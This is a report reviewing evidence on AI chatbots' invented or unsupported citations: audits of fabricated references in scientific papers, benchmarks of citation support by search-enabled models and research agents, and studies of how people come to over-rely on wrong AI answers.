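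**Publication date.** In the same test, 28% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. The newest works had little or no chance of being in the training text. All ten of Naser's models invented more references when he asked for "recent and influential" works than when he asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. Researchers often ask chatbots for recent work, as Linardon and colleagues did.

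In 3,030 answers to questions that did not ask for references, Naser found no formal references. He concludes that prompts induce the problem. That is true in that a model asked for no references cannot invent one, but better wording would not necessarily solve the problem. Grok-4 invented half its references even when explicitly told not to. The number of references requested also matters, since a model that must supply ten cannot stop at the six it can recall correctly. GPT-5-mini, the most accurate of Naser's models, gave about half as many references as most of the others, which is a form of abstention. Xu and colleagues, however, found no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30 references.

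Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from online search either, which is hard to reconcile with the results for ChatGPT Deep Research. This is possibly because they turned on search together with an instruction to reason step by step, so they could not measure the effect of search alone. Also, a model that is allowed to search may not look up every reference.

Studies differ in what they count as an invented reference. Suppose a reference gives the title of a real article but the wrong authors and year. Walters and Wilder would call it fabricated, because they required the authors to match. Chelli and colleagues would call it hallucinated, because two of the three details they checked (title, first author and year) are wrong. Xu and colleagues would accept it as valid, because they compared only titles. In this report, it is a corrupted reference. Bernstein and colleagues counted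 real studies as hallucinated if PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, did not list them.

### Counting the excess in published papers

In audits of published papers, most references that a database fails to match are not inventions. Xu and colleagues ran 2.2 million references from 56,381 conference papers through their software, which flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking these and found 1,301 real works, 490 websites or other non-academic sources, and 739 invalid references.

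Checking 111 million references this way would be impossible. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, instead measured how often matching failed before ChatGPT and counted only the increase. They worked in four steps:

1. They extracted the titles of the references in 2.5 million papers and looked them up in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1%.
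2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed entries that were not academic works. The researchers then repaired badly extracted titles and searched again, which left 1.54% unmatched.
3. They looked up the remainder in Google Scholar. They accepted a title if it had a matching record or if several papers had cited it.
4. They tracked the share still unmatched over time. It was fairly stable until late 2022, and this became the baseline. The excess above it is their estimate of hallucinated references.

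For example, suppose 1% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 1.4% have none now. Among a million new references, 14,000 would have no match. The old rate would account for 10,000 of them. The method would attribute the other 4,000 to language models, but it cannot show which references those are.

| Collection | References examined | Excess rate, August 2025 | Excess references that month |
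|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing) | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (preprints in biology) | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (working papers in social science, law and the humanities) | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical articles) | 19.2 million, from a 10% sample | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN's rate stands out but applies to relatively few references. An excess of 767 at 1.91% implies about 40,000 references that month, compared with about three million in PubMed Central. The PubMed Central figure also implies that the researchers scaled up their count from the 10% sample.

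Zhao and colleagues put the total for 2025 at 146,932. Their data end in August, so the last third of the year is a projection that assumes the trends continued. The projection is not aggressive, since the total averages about 12,200 a month, slightly less than the 12,738 in August. Still, an estimate with this much extrapolation is better read as "roughly 150,000".

The method depends on the baseline staying flat. If authors had begun to cite more obscure sources after 2022, or if databases had become slower to list new works, the excess would have grown even without AI. Zhao and colleagues report that the estimates held up in several sensitivity tests.

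Other features of the method make the estimate too low. An invented reference that several authors have copied can pass the Google Scholar step, and a real title with invented authors passes the first one. The researchers consider their figures very likely a lower bound. That seems right for all kinds of invented references combined, but less certain for the excess, which could be too high or too low.

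### Who cites works that do not exist

The increase is spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few full of invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. On SSRN, the share of these heavily affected papers rose by 2 points, but the share of lightly affected ones grew much faster there too.

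Zhao and colleagues compared affected papers with others from the same field and time. The last author of an affected paper, often the senior one, had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 on arXiv, 63% fewer on bioRxiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. Invented references were also more common in papers by one person or a small team, and in the social sciences and computer science. An inexperienced author knows less of the literature and is less likely to notice an unfamiliar title, and a small team has fewer people to check the reference list.

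By 2025, these authors were publishing about as much as the comparison group. The researchers suggest that language models help inexperienced or careless authors produce more papers and more errors. But they did not observe how anyone wrote a paper.

Invented references also tend to credit prominent scientists. The identifiable scientists named in them had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. The real references in papers with invented references also tended to name prominent authors. Similarly, in the GPT-4o test of 274,000 references, about 90% of the works that existed were among the most-cited tenth of their field.

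### What moderators and journals catch

arXiv's moderators screen submissions but do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected, and these had a much higher rate of hallucinated references, 2.2% by August 2025. Moderators seem to turn away many such papers for other faults. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references got through. (arXiv has since decided to ban researchers who use hallucinated references, according to a *Nature* news article cited by Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*.)

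To see how many hallucinated references journals catch, the researchers took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and checked the published versions. These still contained 85.3% of the hallucinated references. Rates of hallucinated references were lower in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and higher in the least influential tenth, with no clear trend in between.

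Journals may stop many papers with bad references while correcting few of the bad references in the papers they accept. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, reports that Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, finds about ten times as many problem references in submitted manuscripts as in published work. The company's chief executive takes this as a sign that publishers catch a large proportion. One editor told *Nature* that she had rejected a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Both this and Zhao and colleagues' 85.3% can be true, because they followed only preprints that a journal eventually published, which leaves out every paper that journals turned down.

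### Audits that confirm individual references

In May 2026, Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University published a letter in *The Lancet* auditing nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers that appeared in the open-access part of PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their software compared each reference with the database record for its identifier, filtered out harmless mismatches, and searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The researchers classified a reference as fabricated if none of these had the work.

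They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 among papers published between January and mid-February 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate. News reports often gave a twelvefold increase, which is the rise in fabricated references per 10,000 papers, from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025.

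Nine in ten of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. At the other extreme, a 2025 paper on a surgical technique for rerouting urine had 18 among the 30 that the researchers checked. Each fitted the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists as authors. Review articles, which doctors use to learn about the evidence, had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged were still uncorrected.

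Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, went through all 17,842 papers from three major computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. They looked only at references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, whose contents are easy to check. Their software flagged 2,950 papers. They then inspected the flagged references by hand and confirmed a problem in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. More than half of the 295 came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences, where 3.7% of papers were affected. Badalova and Mayr report that in 2026, checks of the final manuscripts for the ACL conference found references to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers.

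*Nature*'s journalists and Grounded AI sampled more than 4,000 publications that five large publishers issued in 2025. Grounded AI's software ranked them by how suspicious they looked, and the journalists checked the top 100. Of these, 65 cited at least one publication that the journalists could not find. If the rate across the whole sample held for all seven million or so scholarly publications from that year, more than 110,000 would be affected. The journalists did not check several hundred other papers that the software flagged as risky, so the true rate in the sample may be higher.

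| Audit | Papers | Share with an invalid reference, earlier | Share with an invalid reference, latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical | 0.04% (2023) | 0.36% (early 2026) |
| Sakai and colleagues | Computational linguistics conferences | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and security conferences | 0.89% (2020–2024 average) | 1.61% (2025) |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, all subjects | not measured | about 1.6% (2025) |

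These percentages are not strictly comparable because the audits used different criteria. Xu and colleagues include 136 references to real works with badly wrong details, and Sakai and colleagues count any reference with at least two key details that match no reliable source. But each audit that covers more than one period kept its method the same throughout and found an increase.

Smaller audits show the same pattern. Picazo-Sanchez and Ortiz-Martin (2026), in *Evaluating the Integrity of LLM-Generated Citations*, found eight fabricated references among 127,063 in papers published in 2023. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, found verifiably fabricated references only in the newest papers. At SIGCSE, a conference in that field, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

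### Why two audits of biomedical papers disagree

Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found there in more than three years of papers. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper, so their rate for late 2025 comes to roughly 0.013% of references, about a twentieth of the 0.27% in Zhao and colleagues' audit.

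The difference is probably due largely to which references each team could check. Topaz and colleagues examined only references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article it lists. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) describes the remaining 23% as excluded. An invented article has no number of its own, so the audit could detect one only if the reference carried another article's number. Any others would have been among the roughly 28 million references that were not checked. In Seifi and Seyfi's test, 54% of the fabricated references had no identifier, compared with 26% of the others. Zhao and colleagues needed only a title, so they could include references with or without an identifier.

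The teams also counted different things. Topaz and colleagues wanted to be sure of each case, and about 91% of the references their system flagged as fabricated were. They did not measure how many it missed, as Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) points out. If they could trace a reference to a real work with a different identifier, they recorded an error rather than a fabrication. Zhao and colleagues counted any growth in unmatched titles, which can include real works that no database lists or whose titles a model had reworded beyond recognition.

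The figure of 4,046 is therefore best read as a minimum. The *Nature* analysis, which did not require a PubMed identifier, found invalid references in about 1.6% of publications from 2025, seven times the *Lancet* rate for that year. This also suggests that the *Lancet* audit missed many cases, although the *Nature* analysis covered all subjects and not only medicine. None of this shows that 0.27% is correct. Someone would have to run both methods on the same papers to find out how much each difference contributes.

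### AI, paper mills and ordinary mistakes

Non-existent references are older than ChatGPT. A paper at a security conference in 2022 cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a 2021 conference paper, but Xu and colleagues checked the proceedings and confirmed that there was no such paper. They found invalid references in just under 1% of papers before 2025. Ordinary error therefore accounts for some of the invalid references found in every hand-checked audit, but it does not easily explain the increase, since there is no obvious reason why authors would have become several times more careless within two years.

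The timing broadly fits AI use, though less neatly than some accounts suggest. Topaz and colleagues say that journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission, so papers written with language models would appear from mid-2024, when the rate of invented references began to climb steeply. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and 200 days later was only mid-2023. Preprints don't wait for a journal, yet Zhao and colleagues found that the steepest rise in invented references in preprints also began in mid-2024. They suggest that people first used chatbots to polish prose and later, as search and research tools arrived, to find references. This is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence for it.

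Zhao and colleagues found better evidence by estimating the use of language models from the wording of arXiv abstracts. Subfields with more signs of AI had more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers. Careless authors might be more likely both to use a chatbot for their prose and to neglect their references, which would produce this link even if the chatbot supplied no references. But carelessness would not explain why the overall rate of hallucinated references rose when it did.

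A few authors have confirmed that a faulty reference in their paper came from a language model. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac received an alert that a paper in a dental journal had cited one of his preprints. The reference listed *Nature* as the journal, and its identifier did not lead to the preprint. One of the paper's authors told *Nature* that the reference was "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion", added by accident during drafting. The dental journal has corrected it.

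The main rival explanation to AI for the rise is paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts or places on the author list. Topaz and colleagues found 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025 that shared two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total, on subjects as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria. They also mention changes in which journals PubMed Central includes. Neither factor explains the rise at computational linguistics conferences, where Sakai and colleagues found 105 affected papers in just the two most selective tracks of EMNLP 2025. Paper mills can also use chatbots, so the mill and AI explanations can both apply to the same paper.

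Language models are the most likely cause of most of the increase, but the evidence does not show where any particular reference came from. Sakai and colleagues warn against assuming that an author used AI, because people also copy references from Google Scholar, reference managers and other papers, all of which may contain invented ones. For example, a 2024 security paper cited a supposed 2018 article on detecting tampered hardware. Xu and colleagues traced the reference to a Google Scholar entry that existed only because other papers had cited the same missing article. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024 in all four of their collections, so an author who has never used a chatbot can now pick up an invented reference from an ordinary search.

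## Answers without sources and sources that do not support the answer

Searching for a title exposes most fabricated references, but it is less useful with search-enabled models because most of the pages they cite exist. The reader has to check whether the page supports the answer and whether the page is reliable.

### Four ways an answer can resist checking

Pompe disease, a rare inherited disorder, can harm the liver when it begins in infancy but seldom does when it begins later. Zampatti, Peconi and colleagues (2024), in *Innovations in Medicine*, report that when someone asked ChatGPT about liver problems in late-onset Pompe disease, it described how the two occur together and cited fabricated references.

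The claim that late-onset Pompe disease harms the liver could also reach a reader in other ways. Of the answers in the table, only the one with a non-existent source was actually given.

| Problem | What the answer offers | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| No source | The claim alone | Research the question from scratch |
| Non-existent source | A plausible article that nobody wrote | Look for the article |
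| Source that does not support the claim | A real article on liver damage in infants with Pompe disease | Read the article and notice that it is about a different form of the disease |
| Unreliable source | A real web page that makes the claim but offers no evidence | Find out who wrote the page and how they know |

When an answer has no source, the reader can at least see that nothing backs it up. The other three answers look alike on the screen, and all look better than the one without a source.

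*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, proposes asking whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader plans to do. A list of links often shows only whether the sources exist, and not always reliably. Hoaxes and propaganda are inadequate sources, but a sound study can be inadequate too if it is out of date or its patients differ from the person asking.

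### How a search-enabled model cites

A search-enabled model typically turns the question into a search query, retrieves pages, writes an answer from them and attaches citations. An error at any of these steps can leave a claim without a source that supports it.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on which steps fail. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they put 150 new multiple-choice questions a day to six chatbots with search switched on. The questions came from that day's articles on six BBC services in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. All three agreed on only 54.5% of the answers, so the share attributed to each cause is approximate.

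A search query can repeat a mistake in the user's question. One question asked what share of a policy plan the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation", a think tank, but the 53% figure came from another organisation. A chatbot that finds the figure but misses the wrong attribution confirms the user's mistake, and it can link to a page where the figure appears. On 100 English questions with planted errors like this one, GPT-5's accuracy was 19%, compared with 88% on ordinary questions. Grok 4 did best, but its accuracy still fell from 96% to 70%.

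Retrieval caused most of the errors on ordinary questions. In 39% of the wrong answers, the chatbot had found nothing relevant. In another 33%, it had found a page on the right subject that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant seafarers. Chatbots answered 10–12%, which was supported by the English-language pages they relied on but was not the answer to the question.

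About a fifth of the errors arose after retrieval, while the model was writing. It sometimes replaced the evidence with assumptions, credited a fact to the wrong person or place, or dropped a qualifier such as "proposed". The cited page does not support such a sentence, even though it is the right page.

A correct answer can still have faulty citations. Chatbots often put their links at the end of a paragraph, so readers have to guess which sentences each link supports. A model may also write a web address from memory instead of copying it from the search results, which is one likely reason some links are broken.

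*DREAM* (2026) tested three open-source deep research agents and gave two of them low citation scores, 4.78 and 1.03, mainly because they rarely cited a source for a claim. The agent that scored 4.78, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, had the highest factuality score of the three, at 58. Its reports may therefore contain much accurate information that readers cannot easily check.

### How often the cited page supports the answer

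Reading every cited page would take people too long, so most studies of citation support use a language model as the judge. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave chatbots and deep research agents 100 research tasks written by experts in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted each statement that had a link, read the text of the linked page and labelled the statement "support" or "not support" depending on whether the page contained enough evidence for it.

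| System | Citations supported | Supported citations per report | Unsupported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 94% | 32 | about 2 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90% | 31 | about 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81% | 111 | about 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78% | 41 | about 12 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 39% | 8 | about 13 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other two. Gemini's agent gave by far the most supported citations, but also the most unsupported ones. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* summarises this benchmark's results as 78–94%, which leaves out the weakest systems.

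*ReportBench* (2025), which asked systems to write academic surveys, found a similar rate for OpenAI Deep Research: 79% of its cited statements matched their sources. For OpenAI's o3, an ordinary model rather than a research agent, the share was only 31%. However, 82% of the statements that o3 made without a citation were correct, according to language models that checked them on the web. Many of its badly cited statements may therefore also have been true, so a failed citation does not show that a claim is false.

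A report's citations can also be mostly accurate but cover few of its claims. Suppose a report makes 100 claims and cites sources for ten of them, and nine of those citations hold up. Its citations are 90% accurate, but a reader can use them to confirm only nine of the 100 claims. *ResearcherBench* (2025) therefore separately measures the share of cited claims that their sources support and the share of all claims that have a citation.

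In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026) tested how four chatbots respond to 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They presented each claim in six wordings, three from a user who wanted to check it and three from a user who believed it. They then split the answers into single factual statements and found the five passages in the cited pages closest in meaning to each statement. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, used these passages to classify each statement as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

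By this measure, the cited pages supported 86% of Perplexity's statements, 85% of GPT-5's, 83% of GPT-4o's and 74% of those from Alibaba's Qwen Chat. If a statement had no citation of its own, the researchers compared it with every page cited in the conversation, so a reader who followed only the nearest link would probably find support less often. But the judge saw only short passages and could have missed evidence elsewhere on a page.

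In medicine, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested in their SourceCheckup study whether statements in chatbots' answers were supported by the sources cited for them. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations*, only 40–70% of the links from models without search were valid, and Wu and colleagues concluded that models with search avoid inventing links. But *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that valid links did not guarantee full support, even for models with search. Suzgun and colleagues, citing the same study, write that 30–50% of medical statements may lack adequate support.

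*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, produced lower scores because it measures something different. Its 100 tasks are based on real requests to Perplexity's research agent, and experts wrote about 39 criteria for each task. About five of these concern citations, such as whether the report cites a particular primary document. A language model is used to check whether a report meets each criterion. Perplexity's own agent had the highest citation score, 64.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 56.2%, Gemini Deep Research with 51.5% and OpenAI's o3 agent with 45.8%.

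A score of 64.6% means that the agent earned about 65% of the available points, not that 35.4% of its citations were unsupported. It could lose points for leaving out an important document even if every link it gave was sound. Perplexity had an obvious interest in the result, but one part of the design worked against its own agent. Experts had to revise a task if Perplexity's agent scored above 90% on it, and this happened to about 45% of the tasks.

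Such scores depend heavily on the judge. Perplexity's best agent earned 70.5% overall when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it came first each time. Newer models have higher totals. Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a leaderboard, listed Claude Mythos 5 at 86.4% in June 2026, in a test that Anthropic ran itself with another of its models as the judge. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% with that judge but 58.8% with a Gemini model. These totals also cover the report's facts, analysis and presentation, so they do not show how much the citations have improved.

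### A real source for an invented disease

A page can support a chatbot's claim and still be worthless, and none of these measures of support would detect that. In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg deliberately created such pages about bixonimania, a disease they had invented. It supposedly causes sore eyes and darkened skin around them after too much blue light from screens. The team described it first in a blog post and then in two preprints by made-up authors.

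The team made the hoax easy for a careful reader to spot. The suffix "-mania" is used in psychiatry, not for eye or skin conditions. The lead author worked at a non-existent university in a non-existent Californian city. One paper thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy" for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise, and the text named the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation" as a funder.

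Chatbots repeated the claims anyway. Microsoft Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. By 2026, some chatbots were suggesting the disease to users who only listed symptoms. A paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, also cited one of the preprints, and the journal retracted the paper in March 2026.

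The preprint cited in *Cureus* existed at the time, so a reader who looked it up could have found it and confirmed that it described bixonimania. The reader would have noticed the problem only by evaluating the preprint itself, though the acknowledgements alone should have been enough to reveal it.

The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. It also does not establish whether each chatbot found the preprints through search or had been trained on them. An invented disease is an unusually hard case in one way, because no doctor had written a page saying it did not exist. After *Nature* reported on the hoax in April 2026, several chatbots began to give correct answers.

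The claims that Vykopal and colleagues used were easier in this respect, because fact-checkers had already published rebuttals. Fact-checking sites made up 16–35% of citations, depending on the chatbot. The researchers rated the other sources mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news outlets for accuracy. Only 0.7–2.3% of the rated sources had low credibility, and these supported at most 1.4% of any chatbot's statements.

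Some conversations were worse than those averages suggest. About one in seven conversations with GPT-4o or GPT-5 cited at least one disinformation site. In answers about the war in Ukraine, the four chatbots together cited about 130 disinformation sources, about three quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets. Qwen Chat seldom used low-credibility sources, but when it did, around 60% of the factual statements in the answer relied on them.

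When GPT-5 reasoned at length before answering, 86% of the sources it cited were credible, compared with 70% otherwise. But the system determined automatically when to do this, in about 10% of conversations, so the difference may partly reflect differences in the questions.

### Whether search has solved the problem

The case for search is strong on accuracy. When Suzgun and colleagues switched search off, the chatbots got 51–61% of the English-language BBC questions right, where guessing among the five options would get 20%. With search on, they got 89–97%. Across all six languages, the scores ranged from 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, 95.0% for Grok 4, 93.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and 90.4% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 85.0% for GPT-5 and 69.0% for the older GPT-4o mini. (Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, which may have given it a slight advantage.)

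Citations have probably improved too. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences from AI search engines, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations*. Most of the search systems tested in 2025 did considerably better, although the tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

The BBC results also have limits. The questions came with five answer options, which people who ask a chatbot about the news do not usually supply. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions in April 2026, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other languages. When answering Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent all their questions from the United States, which may have made this worse.

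These scores measure whether the answer was right, not whether the cited page supported it. GPT-5 gave at least one link in 98% of its answers but came fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro gave links least often, in 85%, and came third. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a connection between linking and accuracy, but readers cannot assume that a chatbot that gives links more often is more accurate. The links usually did not lead to the original report. Claude never cited the BBC and GPT-5 almost never did, probably because the BBC restricts automated copying of its site. Their correct answers came from other sites that carried the same facts.

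With search, a wrong answer can also have a real source that supports it. A reader who looks for a fabricated reference will find that it doesn't exist. But in the case of the Indian seafarers, a reader who followed a link to an English-language source would find a real page on the right subject, with the same figure of 10–12%. A reader who had been unsure would then have good reason to feel more confident in the answer, even though it is wrong.

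A link can help readers even when it does not support the answer. A link to a page about infants with Pompe disease lets a careful reader discover the mistake, while an answer with no source gives them nowhere to start. Vykopal and colleagues and Suzgun and colleagues both warn of the danger that people treat the link itself as evidence, but neither team ran experiments to test how visible sources affect users' behaviour.

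Even readers who are willing to check a report's citations may not have time. In a test by Du and colleagues, Gemini's research agent averaged roughly 137 citations per report. Checking them all at two minutes each would take more than four and a half hours.

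## Why people accept wrong answers from a chatbot

Readers accept wrong answers for reasons besides lack of time. Some never suspect a problem, some check the answer but miss the error, and others doubt the answer but use it anyway. In most experiments on this, researchers deliberately give people wrong advice and record how many follow it.

### Skepticism, verification and reliance

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to AI output. They distinguish skepticism, verification and reliance, which such studies often conflate. Skepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification means checking it against another source, which doesn't always reveal the error. Reliance means letting the answer affect a decision.

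Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a tourist that a museum in Copenhagen is open on Mondays. The tourist could end up at a locked door in several ways.

| What fails | What the tourist does |
|---|---|
| Skepticism | Never wonders whether the opening hours are right |
| Attempting verification | Has doubts but does not look the hours up |
| Finding the error | Looks at a travel site that has the same wrong hours |
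| Reliance | Reads on the museum's own site that it closes on Mondays, but trusts the chatbot more |

Checking a reference can fail in the same way as visiting the travel site, because the identifier on an invented reference may open a real article about something else.

Researchers can't tell from a person's final decision which step failed. A tourist who distrusts all chatbots would ignore wrong opening hours without checking them and avoid a wasted trip, but would also ignore correct hours. All 18 studies in the review examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism, so researchers often have to infer what people thought and did before they decided.

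Skepticism may be rare to begin with. Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that people in ordinary conversation seldom question whether a statement is true unless prompted. Someone who consults a chatbot usually wants to finish a task, not to evaluate the chatbot.

### Rates of overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance is an action and not a feeling of trust, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress. This makes it possible to count:

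**Overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers**

**Underreliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers**

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The user accepts 76 of the right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 14 | 6 | 20 |

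The user accepted 14 of the 20 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 70%, and rejected 4 of the 80 correct ones, an underreliance rate of 5%. Those 14 errors are 14% of all 100 answers and about 16% of the 90 the user accepted, so a percentage means little unless it is clear what it is a percentage of.

This user made the right decision about 82 of the 100 answers. Someone who accepted every answer would have been right about 80. The user rejected six wrong answers but also four correct ones, so their judgement helped very little.

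Suppose the user then switches to a model that is right 95% of the time and becomes less watchful after seeing it succeed so often.

| Per 1,000 questions | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 50 |
| Overreliance rate | 70% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 140 | 45 |
| Wrong answers caught | 60 | 5 |

The user now catches one error in ten instead of three in ten, but accepts about two thirds fewer errors in total. Even a user who caught none would accept only 50 errors. The better model would be more hazardous, as Weidinger and colleagues feared, only if this user asked it more than three times as many questions or trusted it with much more serious ones.

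### Automation bias

Psychologists studied overreliance on machines long before chatbots, in aviation and other jobs where people monitor automatic systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that the bias produces errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A doctor might prescribe a wrong dose because the software recommends it, or overlook a dangerous combination of drugs because no alert appeared.

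The overreliance rate counts only the false statements that users accept, not the omissions they fail to notice. If a chatbot lists a drug's side effects but leaves out the most dangerous one, a user can be harmed even though every statement they accepted was true.

A machine's good record also makes people watch it less closely. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research in which operators checked less for themselves as a system's failure rate dropped. People watching for a rare signal also get worse at noticing it as it becomes rarer and as time passes. These findings support the direction of the change in the invented example, from 70% to 90%, but don't establish its size.

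### Fluent writing as a sign of truth

Unlike a cockpit alarm, a chatbot can defend a wrong answer in well-written paragraphs. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users mistake a polished style for reliability, and that models imitate features of expert writing, such as orderly structure and citations.

Someone who writes clearly about a rare disease and cites the literature has usually studied it, so readers reasonably trust writing like that. A language model can write in the same style whether or not its answer is right, so the style no longer helps readers judge the answer.

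The tendency to believe what is easy to take in also predates chatbots. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 1999 psychology paper on how this ease affects whether people judge a statement true. More recently, the health technology news site Digital Health Insights described a study in *Nature Medicine* in which lay people judged images of skin lesions with the help of AI. They were easily swayed when the AI sounded confident.

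### When a check is worth its cost

Even a suspicious reader will not check everything, and should not. A check is worthwhile when the expected loss from an unchecked error is greater than the cost of the check:

**chance of error × loss if wrong > cost of checking**

Suppose a check takes ten minutes, which the user values at $5.

| Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Worth checking? |
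|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 | $10 | Yes |
| 1% | $200 | $2 | No |
| 1% | $5,000 | $50 | Yes |

The rule assumes that a check always finds the error. If checks find only half of the errors, each check is worth half as much, and the one in the top row would be barely worth making. This is one reason a link to a long document may do little to encourage checking.

The rule also applies to the citations in a research report. In the test by Du and colleagues, about a fifth of the citations from Gemini's research agent did not support the claim. If checking a citation takes two minutes, it is worthwhile when an unsupported one would cause more than about ten minutes of trouble. An unsupported citation in a medical guideline could easily cause that much trouble, but one in a report someone reads for a hobby might not.

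Some evidence suggests that people accept wrong answers partly because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Participants with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer of them.

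People can follow the rule and still check too little if they underestimate the chance of error. The loss may also fall on someone else. A doctor who skips a check saves time, but the patient bears most of the risk. Similarly, an author who skips a check leaves most of the risk to the paper's readers.

### Doctors given flawed advice

Training in AI does not stop people from accepting wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

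Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as the usual medical resources. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

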